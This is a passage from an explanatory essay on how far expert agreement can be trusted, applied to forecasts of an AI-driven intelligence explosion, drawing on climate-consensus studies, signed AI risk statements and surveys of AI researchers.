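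Cooke also found that agreement within a panel did not predict how well it performed. In well-calibrated panels, the experts whose ranges were right and wrong on the same questions as their colleagues' did better, while in badly calibrated panels the dissenters did better. So an outsider can't judge how good a panel is by how much its members agree. Cooke's panels estimated uncertain quantities, so his result has little bearing on well-tested scientific theories, but forecasting a strong singularity is much more like what his experts did.

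Correlation between experts' opinions isn't always bad, though. The philosopher Boaz Miller points out in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that when experts criticise each other and divide up the work, their opinions become less independent but often better. A committee that has argued for a month may have fewer independent opinions than on its first day and still be more likely to be right.

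### People who choose their field

The philosopher Alvin Goldman also proposed a test for when agreement counts as evidence. As Miller describes it, a second person's agreement adds weight to a claim only if that person is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own belief.

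People who select themselves into a field can fail this test even if none of them copies anyone else's opinion. Suppose 90% of those who join a field would agree with its central claim if it were true, and 85% would agree if it were false, because the people who want to join are those who already believe it. Learning that a member agrees then multiplies the odds of the claim by 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06. An outsider who gave the claim a 20% chance (odds of one to four) should now give it about 21%.

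Weak evidence from many experts can add up. If 100 members of a field had formed their opinions independently and exactly 90 agreed, the odds that the claim is true would roughly triple. But this calculation requires knowing in advance that a false claim would have produced 85% agreement rather than 90%, and nobody knows a field that precisely. If the members' opinions provide only as much evidence as those of about three independent people, and all three agree, the odds are multiplied by only about 1.2.

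Believers can reasonably reply that people may join a field because its arguments are good. Nearly everyone who becomes an oncologist already believes that cancer exists, and this is no reason to discount oncologists. If good arguments attract people, a false claim would attract far fewer believers. Suppose only 30% of the people joining would agree if the claim were false. One member's agreement would then triple the odds that the claim is true, raising the outsider's probability from 20% to 43%. So the two sides disagree about how many members would believe the claim if it were false.

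The most direct test for self-selection would be an experiment that recruited researchers with no strong opinion, paid a random half of them to study the strong singularity for several months, and compared their answers with those of the other half. It would also help to ask people who have left the field why they left. If those who lost confidence in the claim tend to leave, agreement among those who remain will exaggerate how convincing the evidence is. Researchers could also survey people who had to study the question for a different reason, such as economists asked to review a report on it. If they come to agree as often as the volunteers do, self-selection is a less likely explanation.

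Astrobiology, the study of possible life beyond Earth, allows two rough checks of this kind. *Do aliens exist?*, by the philosopher of science Peter Vickers, reports surveys from 2024 in which 86.6% of 521 astrobiologists agreed that at least basic life probably exists elsewhere in the universe. So did 88.4% of the 534 scientists from other fields who replied. These similar figures give no sign that astrobiology attracts unusually strong believers, but they could also mean that studying astrobiology teaches people little about this question.

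The other check is whether members of a field reject weak evidence for something they would like to be true. In 2025 astronomers announced possible signs of life on a distant planet, K2-18b. According to *Does a distant alien world harbor promising signs of life?* (2026), only 6.6% of 496 astrobiologists in a survey sent out eight days later agreed that scientists had probably found life there. They were hard to convince even though they believe in alien life and have made careers out of looking for it. Someone could similarly ask believers in a strong singularity to judge a poor argument for it alongside a good one.

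### Miller's conditions

Miller argues that an outsider who can't check a claim may accept it because of a consensus only if shared knowledge is the best explanation of that consensus. There are always other explanations, such as luck, a shared bias, or a decision to present a united front. Miller's example of a united front is a 1956 report by the US National Academy of Sciences on atomic radiation, in which leading geneticists concealed major disagreements about safe doses. They feared physicists would otherwise claim the subject for themselves, and they thought the public couldn't cope with scientific uncertainty.

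He argues that knowledge is likely to be the best explanation if a consensus meets three conditions:

1. Social calibration: the experts share standards of evidence, formal methods and a basic picture of the subject, so that they are really agreeing about the same thing.
2. Apparent consilience of evidence: several different kinds of evidence seem to support the claim, and the experts aren't ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
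3. Social diversity: the people who agree differ in background, interests and sources of money.

Each condition is a matter of degree. A consensus that fails them may still be right, and its members may have excellent reasons, but an outsider would have to examine those reasons rather than rely on the agreement alone.

Social calibration excludes agreements that depend on vague words. Miller cites a 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, where countries agreed on a document that left terms such as "reproductive rights" open to different interpretations. "Singularity" is also open to different interpretations. Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion without an economic boom, while other people expect the boom. A survey that used only the word "singularity" could count them as agreeing.

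Agreement in an ordinary opinion survey may also be accidental. The sociologist Steve Fuller calls a consensus accidental when people reach the same answer separately and for their own reasons, possibly after understanding the question differently. His standard example is a poll of randomly chosen people. Miller accepts that an accidental consensus can't be a consensus based on knowledge, but he thinks Fuller demands too much uniformity. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics means, but Miller thinks they have enough in common because they use the same mathematics and accept the same experiments. Forecasters of a strong singularity have no comparable shared method. Some extend trends in AI performance, some use models of economic growth, and others compare AI with past technologies.

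The condition about evidence came from a dispute over whether a large and varied group could all be wrong together. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker had argued that knowledge best explains a consensus if nobody was forced into it, the group is large, and its members share no bias or interest that could explain their agreement. Miller replies that different biases sometimes push people the same way. For example, for about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. A prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the rival theory, that bacteria were responsible, and physiologists thought bacteria couldn't live in the stomach. Drug companies were selling antacids to patients who needed them for years, and a single course of antibiotics would have ended that business. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured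 himself with antibiotics, and he later shared a Nobel Prize with Robin Warren.

Something similar could happen with AI. Companies that sell AI, their investors, and campaigners who warn that AI is dangerous have very different interests, but all gain when people think AI will soon be extremely powerful. Agreement between a company and its fiercest critics is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears, though this shared incentive doesn't make any of them wrong.

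Miller illustrates the need for social diversity with an imaginary consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. Epidemiologists and chemists both support it with studies that look sound and use different methods. Then an outsider discovers that tobacco companies paid for all the studies. The evidence still seems to fit together, but the companies' money now explains the consensus better than knowledge does. Diversity also protects against influences that nobody has thought of, as randomising a medical trial does.

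The size of a consensus also matters. The blog Vridar (2025) quotes a passage arguing that a consensus is usually large enough if it includes hundreds of people in different places, institutions and professions. If only a handful of people are competent or interested enough to have an opinion on an obscure topic, they may well know the answer, but outsiders can't tell this from their agreement and have to follow their reasoning. Anyone who hears that the few full-time specialists on the strong singularity agree with each other is in roughly this position.

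### How researchers counted the climate consensus

Karnofsky's imagined sceptic wanted to wait for a consensus like the one among climate scientists. Researchers have measured that consensus by surveying scientists, classifying people who signed public statements, and reading papers. Critics have attacked all three methods.

For *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2009), Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman invited 10,257 earth scientists to fill in a short online questionnaire, and 3,146 (31%) replied. One question was whether human activity is a "significant contributing factor" in changing global temperatures. Of all who replied, 82% said yes. Among those who named climate science as their speciality and had published more than half of their recent peer-reviewed papers on climate change, 75 of the 77 who answered the question said yes (97%). Among economic geologists,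 who study deposits such as metals and oil, 47% said yes.

The 97% therefore comes from only 77 people. The question was also easy to agree with, since someone who thought human activity caused much less than half of the warming could still have called it "significant". But the easy question doesn't explain why agreement rose as the group narrowed to active specialists, because everyone answered the same question.

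In *Expert credibility in climate change* (2010), William Anderegg and colleagues classified researchers by their views without surveying them. They collected 1,372 names from public statements for and against the mainstream view and from the list of scientists who had contributed to a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. They classed 903 as convinced that human greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming and 472 as unconvinced, with three people in both groups. They then ranked the 908 researchers who had at least 20 publications on climate by how much they had published. The unconvinced made up 2% of the top 50, 3% of the top 100 and 2.5% of the top 200.

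This design shows how strongly an eligibility rule can affect a result. Before the publication requirement, about 66% of the names were classed as convinced. The requirement removed about 80% of the unconvinced and fewer than 10% of the convinced, so roughly 90% of those who remained were convinced, and the ranking raised the figure to 97% or 98%. The 66% doesn't measure opinion among climate scientists in general, because people who sign statements aren't a representative sample of their profession and those who signed nothing were mostly missing. The study also counted contributors to the IPCC report as convinced because they had worked on it, without asking their views.

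Lawrence Bodenstein objected in a letter to the journal that publication counts are a poor substitute for expertise. He argued that a scientist who has spent a career on a subject is an expert even if others publish more. The majority in a field may also find it easier to get papers published. Anderegg and colleagues had reported that changing the minimum number of publications, which they set at 20, made no important difference to their results. That answers the suspicion that they chose the minimum to get the result they wanted, but not the objection to counting publications at all.

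For *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013), John Cook and colleagues had volunteers read the abstracts of 11,944 papers from 1991 to 2011 that mentioned "global warming" or "global climate change", and rate whether each one endorsed the view that humans were causing warming. Of the abstracts, 66.4% took no position, 32.6% endorsed the view, 0.7% rejected it and 0.3% were uncertain. Among those that took a position, 97.1% endorsed it.

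Critics argued over how to treat the two-thirds that took no position. If they count, only a third of the papers endorsed the consensus. Cook and colleagues thought this misleading, because authors don't use a short abstract to repeat what their readers already accept. They also asked the papers' authors to rate their own full papers, and about 1,200 authors rated 2,142 of them. The share with no position fell to 35.5%, and 97.2% of the papers that took a position endorsed the consensus. This is good evidence that many of the papers whose abstracts took no position agreed with the consensus, though only about one in seven of the authors contacted replied.

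David Legates and colleagues applied a much stricter threshold, counting only abstracts that explicitly stated that humans had caused most of the warming since 1950. They found 41, or 0.3% of the total. That figure is a poor measure of disagreement, because almost none of the other abstracts denied that humans were the main cause. The economist Richard Tol criticised the choice of papers and the consistency of the ratings, and estimated that correcting the errors would lower the 97% to about 91%. Cook's team replied that Tol's correction required about 300 more papers rejecting the consensus, which nobody had found. Tol didn't doubt that the literature overwhelmingly supported human-caused warming.

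In a blog post on the project's history, Cook, BaerbelW and colleagues (2026) report that 97% of "relevant climate papers" agreed. "Relevant" here excludes papers that took no position. Their study also counted papers and not people, so a scientist who wrote twenty papers could count twenty times.

The dispute over exact percentages matters less because the methods have different weaknesses. Doran and Zimmerman's figure came from a small group of specialists, Anderegg's team relied on lists of signatures, and Cook's team had to interpret abstracts. If the field were divided, these different faults would be unlikely to all produce figures near 97%.

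### What carries over to a strong singularity

Anyone counting opinions about a strong singularity could copy several good practices from these studies. Doran and Zimmerman asked a wide group the same question and published the results for narrower groups within it. Cook's team published the share of papers with no position, which let critics recalculate the result. Several teams used different methods, so readers can check whether the answer depends on the method.

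The reason for trusting climate specialists doesn't carry over to AI. Climate scientists share measurements from thermometers, satellites and ice cores, and they have tested their models against that data. The studies above concerned the cause of warming that had already happened. Nobody has measured an AI-driven tenfold speed-up in technology, and no one can test a model of it against earlier cases. Researchers can measure some of the ingredients, such as how quickly ideas become harder to find or how much AI helps researchers now, but a forecast of a strong singularity has to extrapolate far beyond those measurements.

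This affects how to interpret agreement that rises as the group becomes more specialized. Climate specialists know data that an economic geologist may never have looked at, and their rivals can use the same data to show they are wrong. This knowledge plausibly explains much of the difference between 47% and 97%. If support for a strong singularity were also higher among people who study the question full time than among AI researchers in general, better knowledge might again be the reason. But these specialists have had far fewer chances to discover that they were wrong, so self-selection would remain a serious alternative explanation.

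Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, contrasted climate change, where experts broadly agreed on the basics, with superintelligence, where they disagreed about whether anyone would build it, when, with what design and with what effects. The paper is nine years old, and a lot has happened in AI since, so it isn't good evidence of how much experts disagree today. But its explanation, that the disagreement reflects how hard it is to forecast future technologies, still applies to a strong singularity.

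Predicting AI's effects is more like predicting future warming than identifying the cause of past warming. How hot the world will be in 2100 depends on future policy and technology as well as physics, so scientists who agree that humans cause warming can still disagree about the temperature. Similarly, AI researchers could agree that AI already speeds up some of their work and still disagree widely about what it will do to the whole economy.

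### Polling scientists quickly

In *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, Vickers, Adamo and colleagues describe a June 2023 trial of Vickers's method for asking thousands of scientists one question at a time. They compiled lists of scientists by department and qualifications, not by opinion, at 30 institutions in 12 countries. At nearly all the institutions, a local academic emailed colleagues a link to a "10 second survey" with a single statement and five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each scientist received a personal code, so nobody could vote twice and outsiders couldn't vote. The codes recorded each voter's institution and broad field, and the organisers deleted them when the survey closed.

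One survey asked 20,085 scientists whether science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. Of the 6,807 who answered, 93.2% agreed. The response rate of 33.9% is high for such surveys. For comparison, the paper cites examples including a leading climate survey, which reached 25%, and a survey on the origin of COVID-19, which reached 14.8%.

The result is a useful measure of how much agreement such a poll can find, even on one of the most settled questions. Vickers and colleagues suggest that some of the missing 7% chose "neutral" to avoid answering, some think nothing in science is ever beyond reasonable doubt, and a few may enjoy disagreeing. One participant explained that a virus triggers COVID-19 but that lifestyle and other illnesses also cause it. Lack of expertise doesn't seem to explain much, because 93.5% of the physicists agreed. So 90% agreement in a poll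 on a strong singularity would be close to the practical maximum, and it would be unfair to demand 99%.

In the trial, agreement was 95.2% after the first 4,505 responses, but only about 89% among the 2,302 people who answered in the second half of the survey. If people who answer late resemble people who never answer, the final figure was a little too high. A survey of astrobiologists that used the same method showed a similar drop, from 88.8% after three days to 86.5% at the end.

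Vickers's group is now the Centre for Scientific Community Opinion Polling and Evaluation. According to its Durham University page, more than 80 institutions have provisionally agreed to take part between 2024 and 2027. In the news story on K2-18b, Cook, whose team counted the climate abstracts, praised rapid polls but warned against surveying too many kinds of scientist. He noted that agreement on climate is higher among climate scientists than among earth scientists in general. Vickers replied that narrowing the group can bias the sample and lose minority opinions that later prove important. Cook has the better case on climate, because the specialists have relevant data that others lack. For a strong singularity, Vickers's worry about bias is harder to dismiss, and the safest course is to poll both a wide group and a narrow one.

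The wording of the statement would need as much care as the choice of people. Vickers notes that even a pessimist should agree that life probably exists somewhere in the universe. If there are 100 billion billion habitable worlds, and life has a one in a billion billion chance of starting on each, it should still have started on about a hundred of them. High agreement with that statement is therefore weak evidence that scientists think life is common. Similarly, many people who don't expect a strong singularity would agree that "AI will one day greatly speed up technology". A useful statement would include the working definition and a date.

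The result would also depend on how the organiser treated neutral answers. Among the 521 astrobiologists, 451 agreed that basic alien life is likely, 60 were neutral and 10 disagreed. Agreement is 86.6% with the neutral answers included and 97.8% without them, and Vickers recommends publishing both figures. The difference is modest because only 12% were neutral. If half of all AI researchers were neutral about a strong singularity and 40% agreed, excluding the neutral answers would raise agreement from 40% to 80%.

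## Signed statements and published predictions

A list of signatures shows how many people endorsed a text, not how many read it and declined. If 350 AI researchers sign a letter, they could be half of a field of 700 or 1% of a field of 35,000. Collections of published predictions also underrepresent doubters, because people who don't expect something to happen seldom publish a date for it. Anderegg's team classified climate researchers using signed statements from both sides, but the two best-known statements about advanced AI gave people no way to register disagreement.

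### Two statements about risk

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks this risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers working in AI had signed it. The Center's own list is more mixed. It separates "AI Scientists", such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, from "Other Notable Figures", who include a congressman, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

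The sentence contains no probability, date or growth rate. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it, and so could someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus but expects no intelligence explosion. Eric Horvitz signed it 14 years after he co-chaired the AAAI panel that doubted an intelligence explosion. He may have changed his mind, or he may have thought all along that an unlikely catastrophe deserved attention.

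The Future of Life Institute published the second statement, its *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories included both scientists and celebrities. They ask governments for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The preamble describes superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet, as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

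CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern* reported more than 700 signatories on release. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* soon reported over 50,000, and the Future of Life Institute later counted 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. This growth shows that the campaign reached many people, but the total is almost no evidence of what experts think, since members of the public could sign too.

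This statement takes the policy position that nobody should build superintelligence yet, without predicting whether anyone will. One signatory was Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics whose published estimates of AI's effect on growth are small, so a signature shouldn't be counted as a prediction of explosive growth.

In the launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) went further than the signed statement. Hardin wrote that leading AI experts believe superintelligence is less than ten years away, but nobody agreed to that forecast by signing. Hardin also wrote of a "growing global consensus" that rushing ahead without safeguards could be catastrophic, and quoted the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that "experts want to ban it". Some experts do want a ban, but while the announcement included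 a poll to support its claims about the American public, it had no equivalent figure for experts.

### From signatures to "the field"

Other writers then cite such statements as evidence of what experts in general think. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) says there is "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophic outcomes from misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with people's) are a significant threat that should be addressed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the current name of Yudkowsky's institute, and propose a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a halt to the most advanced AI development.

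They support this with the 2023 statement, which they say "hundreds of luminaries" signed, and with Bengio's remark that year that he saw a 20% probability of catastrophe. They also cite warnings from the heads of AI companies, such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had put the chance of something going badly wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%. Their only figure for the share of experts who hold a view comes from a 2023 survey that invited authors from top AI conferences. Of those who answered, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

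So 62% of the respondents put the chance below 10%. The sentence about consensus can still be true, since a person who sees a 5% chance of extinction may well call it a significant threat, but only if the threshold for "significant" is very low. Scher and colleagues also write in their introduction that experts "differ in their assessment of the situation". They are more cautious about the intelligence explosion. They write that "we may see a feedback loop" if AI automates AI research, and they don't claim that the field agrees. A reader who remembers only "consensus in the field" could easily think it referred to the intelligence explosion.

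The same habit appears in newer campaigns. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026) began with the words "Experts agree that", followed by a claim about where the "breakneck pursuit" of AI that can build itself will lead. Campaigners for a policy have an obvious reason to write this way, and it is not deceptive if they believe it, but the phrase does not specify which experts agree or how many were asked.

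A paper published on 28 September 2026 is much closer to an endorsement of the forecast. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reported that leading AI scientists were warning of a rapid intelligence explosion that the world isn't ready for. 정 (2026), in the Korean news report *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, wrote that the paper has 22 authors. They include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta. They define an intelligence explosion as years of technical progress happening in months. Two years of progress in two months would be a twelvefold speed-up, so this is about as fast as a strong singularity.

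The paper also cites evidence that AI wrote more than 80% of the code that developers approved at Anthropic in May 2026, compared with less than 10% in January 2025. It says that AI could largely automate complex research projects within two years, including some that now take months. But *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) summarises the central claim as being that automating AI research "could trigger" an intelligence explosion. This commits the authors to thinking that an explosion is possible and serious enough for governments to act on, but not to thinking it more likely than not, or to any figure for economic growth.

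### What eminent names are worth

There is still a reasonable case for treating such names as evidence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the two most cited computer scientists, three winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), the chief executives of three leading laboratories, and scientists who built famous systems such as AlphaGo. These people understand the technology and risked their reputations by signing. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or through personal contact.

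The names also count against the sceptical argument that no serious researcher worries about advanced AI, since a few famous examples are enough to refute it. In 2009 Hanson could treat the dismissal of Yudkowsky's views as the normal academic position. After 2023 nobody could fairly say that only outsiders worry about advanced AI, and after September 2026 nobody could fairly say that only outsiders worry about an intelligence explosion.

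Famous names are much weaker evidence of what most researchers believe, because the organisers could look at who had signed and then choose which distinctions to mention. A fairer method is to start with a group whose membership was already fixed, such as the seven people who wrote three standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning. The signatories listed in the press release include both authors for AI, two of the three for deep learning, and one of the two for reinforcement learning. That makes five of seven, or 71%. This is a striking majority in a group that nobody assembled with extinction in mind, though seven people are very few and the statement was about risk.

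Not signing is also ambiguous. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, didn't sign. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted his absence, and the Center's press release pointed out that no leader from Meta had signed. LeCun argues publicly that superintelligent machines would have no innate desire to preserve themselves. Someone can believe this and still expect such machines to be built, so his missing signature is evidence about his view of the danger, not about whether he expects a singularity.

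Other researchers publicly reject the forecast itself. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would transform the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly however fast the tools improve. Thorstad rejects the growth assumptions behind the intelligence explosion. These are serious objections from people who have studied the question, so experts are not unanimous. But neither these objections nor Hinton's and Bengio's signatures can show what most experts think, because they record only the views of individuals.

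### The International AI Safety Report

Believers and sceptics have also both worked on the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Governments at a 2023 summit in Britain had asked for a regular scientific assessment of advanced AI. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including an advisory panel with members nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Davidson and Kapoor were among the writers, and Hinton, Acemoglu and Narayanan were senior advisers.

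The report describes four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, developed by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Progress could stall, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960. It could also slow, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate until AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work. Bengio and colleagues consider all four plausible and write that there is "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely".

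They write that experts disagree about whether automating AI research could dramatically accelerate AI progress in the coming decade. They cite a pilot study that asked whether AI might soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median probability was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. If AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, the estimate is 18%, evidently up from the superforecasters' 8%.

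Six years of AI progress in two years is a threefold speed-up of AI alone. A strong singularity requires a tenfold speed-up of technology as a whole, so anyone who answered consistently should have given a strong singularity a lower probability over the same period.

Bengio and colleagues also write in the report that expert opinion "varies greatly" on the chance that people will lose control of AI. Some experts consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the harm would be so great. This disagreement is hard to reconcile with a consensus on anything stronger than that the risk is "worth addressing".

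Documents with this many contributors tend to use wording that everyone can accept, and "experts disagree" is the easiest to accept. The contributors also didn't vote, and according to the disclaimer, the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any one of them. But Bengio, who chaired the report, also signed both statements and co-wrote the September paper, so he had good reason to report a consensus that AI was about to speed up its own development if he had seen one. Because he put his name to "little expert consensus", the phrase is better evidence than it would be from a sceptic.

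The report covers evidence published before December 2025. Since then, 정 reports, the share of AI research and development tasks that AI completed with people only supervising rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Experts who were undecided in 2025 may have made up their minds.

### Counting old predictions

Researchers can collect predictions that people have already published instead of asking experts directly. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which researchers at Yudkowsky's institute had gathered. Of these, 95 included a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range.

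Armstrong and Sotala expected experts to do badly. People become good at judgements they make repeatedly and get quick feedback on, and nobody gets feedback on when human-level AI will arrive, because it has never existed. The data seemed to confirm this. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 13 of the 33 (39%) they classed as non-expert. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern, and they concluded that there was no sign that expertise improved the predictions.

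AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, noticed that the published data didn't record whether each person was an expert. It did record how each person had reached the prediction, using eight categories such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions were labelled "expert authority", which seems to have meant that they rested on an expert's unexplained judgement. Sotala suggested that he and Armstrong must have read these as a list of experts, and both agreed that the finding was an error.

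Because of the mistake, I. J. Good, Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appeared at least once as an expert and at least once as a non-expert. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter counted as non-experts, while the journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert.

Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by who made them. One group was researchers who work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of tasks people can.

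| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

In the corrected table, experts give earlier dates than laypeople, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The claim that the two groups make the same predictions therefore no longer has any support. The table doesn't show that experts are more accurate.

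The finding that predictions disagree enormously still holds, because it doesn't depend on who counts as an expert. Gaps of 50 years were common. The argument about missing feedback also holds, as does a smaller result against the joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala could check (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. The resemblance to failed predictions is less informative than it seems, because a prediction of AI in 80 years had hardly had time to fail.

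### Do optimists choose the field?

The gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is an example of the self-selection problem. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that the median AGI researcher in the database expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI, who in turn was more optimistic than people outside the field.

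AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* offers three explanations. AGI researchers may be too hopeful about their own projects, as people usually are. They may be close enough to the work to see something others will learn later. Or people who already expected AGI soon may have chosen to work on it. AI Impacts thought this selection effect was probably part of the answer, but couldn't rule out expertise. It suggested treating the two-decade difference as roughly the largest bias that selection could have caused.

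AGI researchers were also overrepresented. Of the 41 statements in the database made since 2000, 13 came from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers, although AGI was then a small part of AI research. The average of the predicted dates would have been earlier than a typical AI researcher's prediction.

AI has advanced quickly since AI Impacts wrote, which makes the early dates look better and gives the second explanation more weight. The old predictions are worth scoring again, by group, against what AI can do now. Even a good score would only show that AGI researchers had been right about human-level AI, because the database doesn't cover how fast technology or the economy would grow afterwards.

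People's choices about what to publish also bias the record of predictions. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten imaginary authors who each write a book about the year 2050 and each expect AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect AI by 2050 mention it, but the other five leave it out because it isn't part of the world they are describing. Someone who collected predictions from the ten books would therefore find only the five that put AI before 2050.

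The real effect seems to be smaller. AI Impacts (2015) estimated that the median date predicted in public statements was less than a decade earlier than the median date in surveys. A gap that size matters little for predictions about the century but a lot for predictions about the next five or ten years.

### A panel of eleven

Thinkers360, a company that connects brands with business experts and influencers, asked eleven of its "top thought leaders" whether they agreed that the singularity would happen in the 21st century. It defined the singularity as the point at which AI "surpasses human intelligence and drives a new era of exponential, unpredictable change". Three strongly agreed, five agreed, one was neutral and two disagreed, which the company reported as "a clear consensus among our experts".

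Unlike the signed statements, this panel had a known number of members, and 73% of them agreed. But the company picked the members from its own network. Most run or advise businesses, and one is a professor emeritus known for work on human resources. None had to give a probability or a growth rate, and the deadline was about 75 years away.

The eight who agreed also meant different things. Olivier Gomez, a consultant, expected explosive change before 2050. Thomas Koulopoulos, the founder of a consulting firm, wrote that the singularity is a slope people have been sliding down for some time, not an event. Kathleen Walch of the Project Management Institute chose "agree" but doubted that AI would surpass human intelligence in any clear-cut way, and wrote that AI demands attention "whether or not the singularity arrives this century".

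## Surveys of AI researchers

Survey organizers can decide in advance who belongs to a profession, ask them all the same question and report how many didn't reply, none of which is possible with a list of signatures. The longest-running survey of AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts carried out in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly the same questions each time. Some of those questions are about an intelligence explosion.

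*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results of AI Impacts' 2024 wave. The respondents had all published at leading AI venues, and the paper's subtitle summarizes their answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Expected dates for advanced AI thus seem to have moved earlier again, as they had in 2023. But a researcher can expect advanced AI sooner without expecting technology to speed up more sharply once it exists. AI Impacts has published the full spread of answers about that speed-up from the 2023 wave, which was larger.

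### How the 2023 wave worked

Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in a leading AI journal. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. In October 2023, 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The full results appeared in a journal in October 2025.

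Requiring publication at a leading venue meets the criteria set out earlier for a fair eligibility rule, and Grace and colleagues also registered their survey and analysis plans in advance. The choice of venues seems to matter little, since authors from the four venues added in 2023 gave almost the same date for HLMI as authors from the two used before. The rule selects people who know AI research, but Grace and colleagues note that this doesn't make them experts in forecasting.

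Grace and colleagues described the topic in their survey invitation only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on AI risk would have little reason to reply more often than others. They first offered $50 to one trial group and nothing to another. They then offered everyone $50 because the paid group had replied much more often. They also sent several reminders.

Each participant saw a random selection of the questions, often in one of several wordings. This kept the survey to about 16 minutes and showed how much the wording affected the answers. Only 879 of the 2,778 participants answered a question about an intelligence explosion, each in one of three versions. Because the selection was random, these smaller groups should resemble the full set of respondents, but with about 300 answers per version, a percentage can easily be five or six points off by chance.

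### Is the argument for an explosion correct?

In one version, participants rated how likely it was that an argument about AI progress was "broadly correct". The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. This feedback loop "could" then make progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Except for the part about economic growth, this is very close to the working definition of a strong singularity.

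The median answer was "about even chance", but the answers varied widely. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the full distribution for 299 respondents, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the answers to the same question from 2016.

| How likely the argument is to be broadly correct | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 9% |
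| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 23% |

Support for the argument in 2023 depends on who counts as a supporter. It was 29% if only respondents who called the argument likely or quite likely count, and 53% if those who answered "about even" are included. Counting everyone who put the chance above 20% raises it to 77%, and a 10% threshold would give at least that. Only 9% were highly confident. The share who thought the argument more likely right than wrong must lie between 29% and 53%, but the exact figure is unknown because "about even" covers both sides of 50%.

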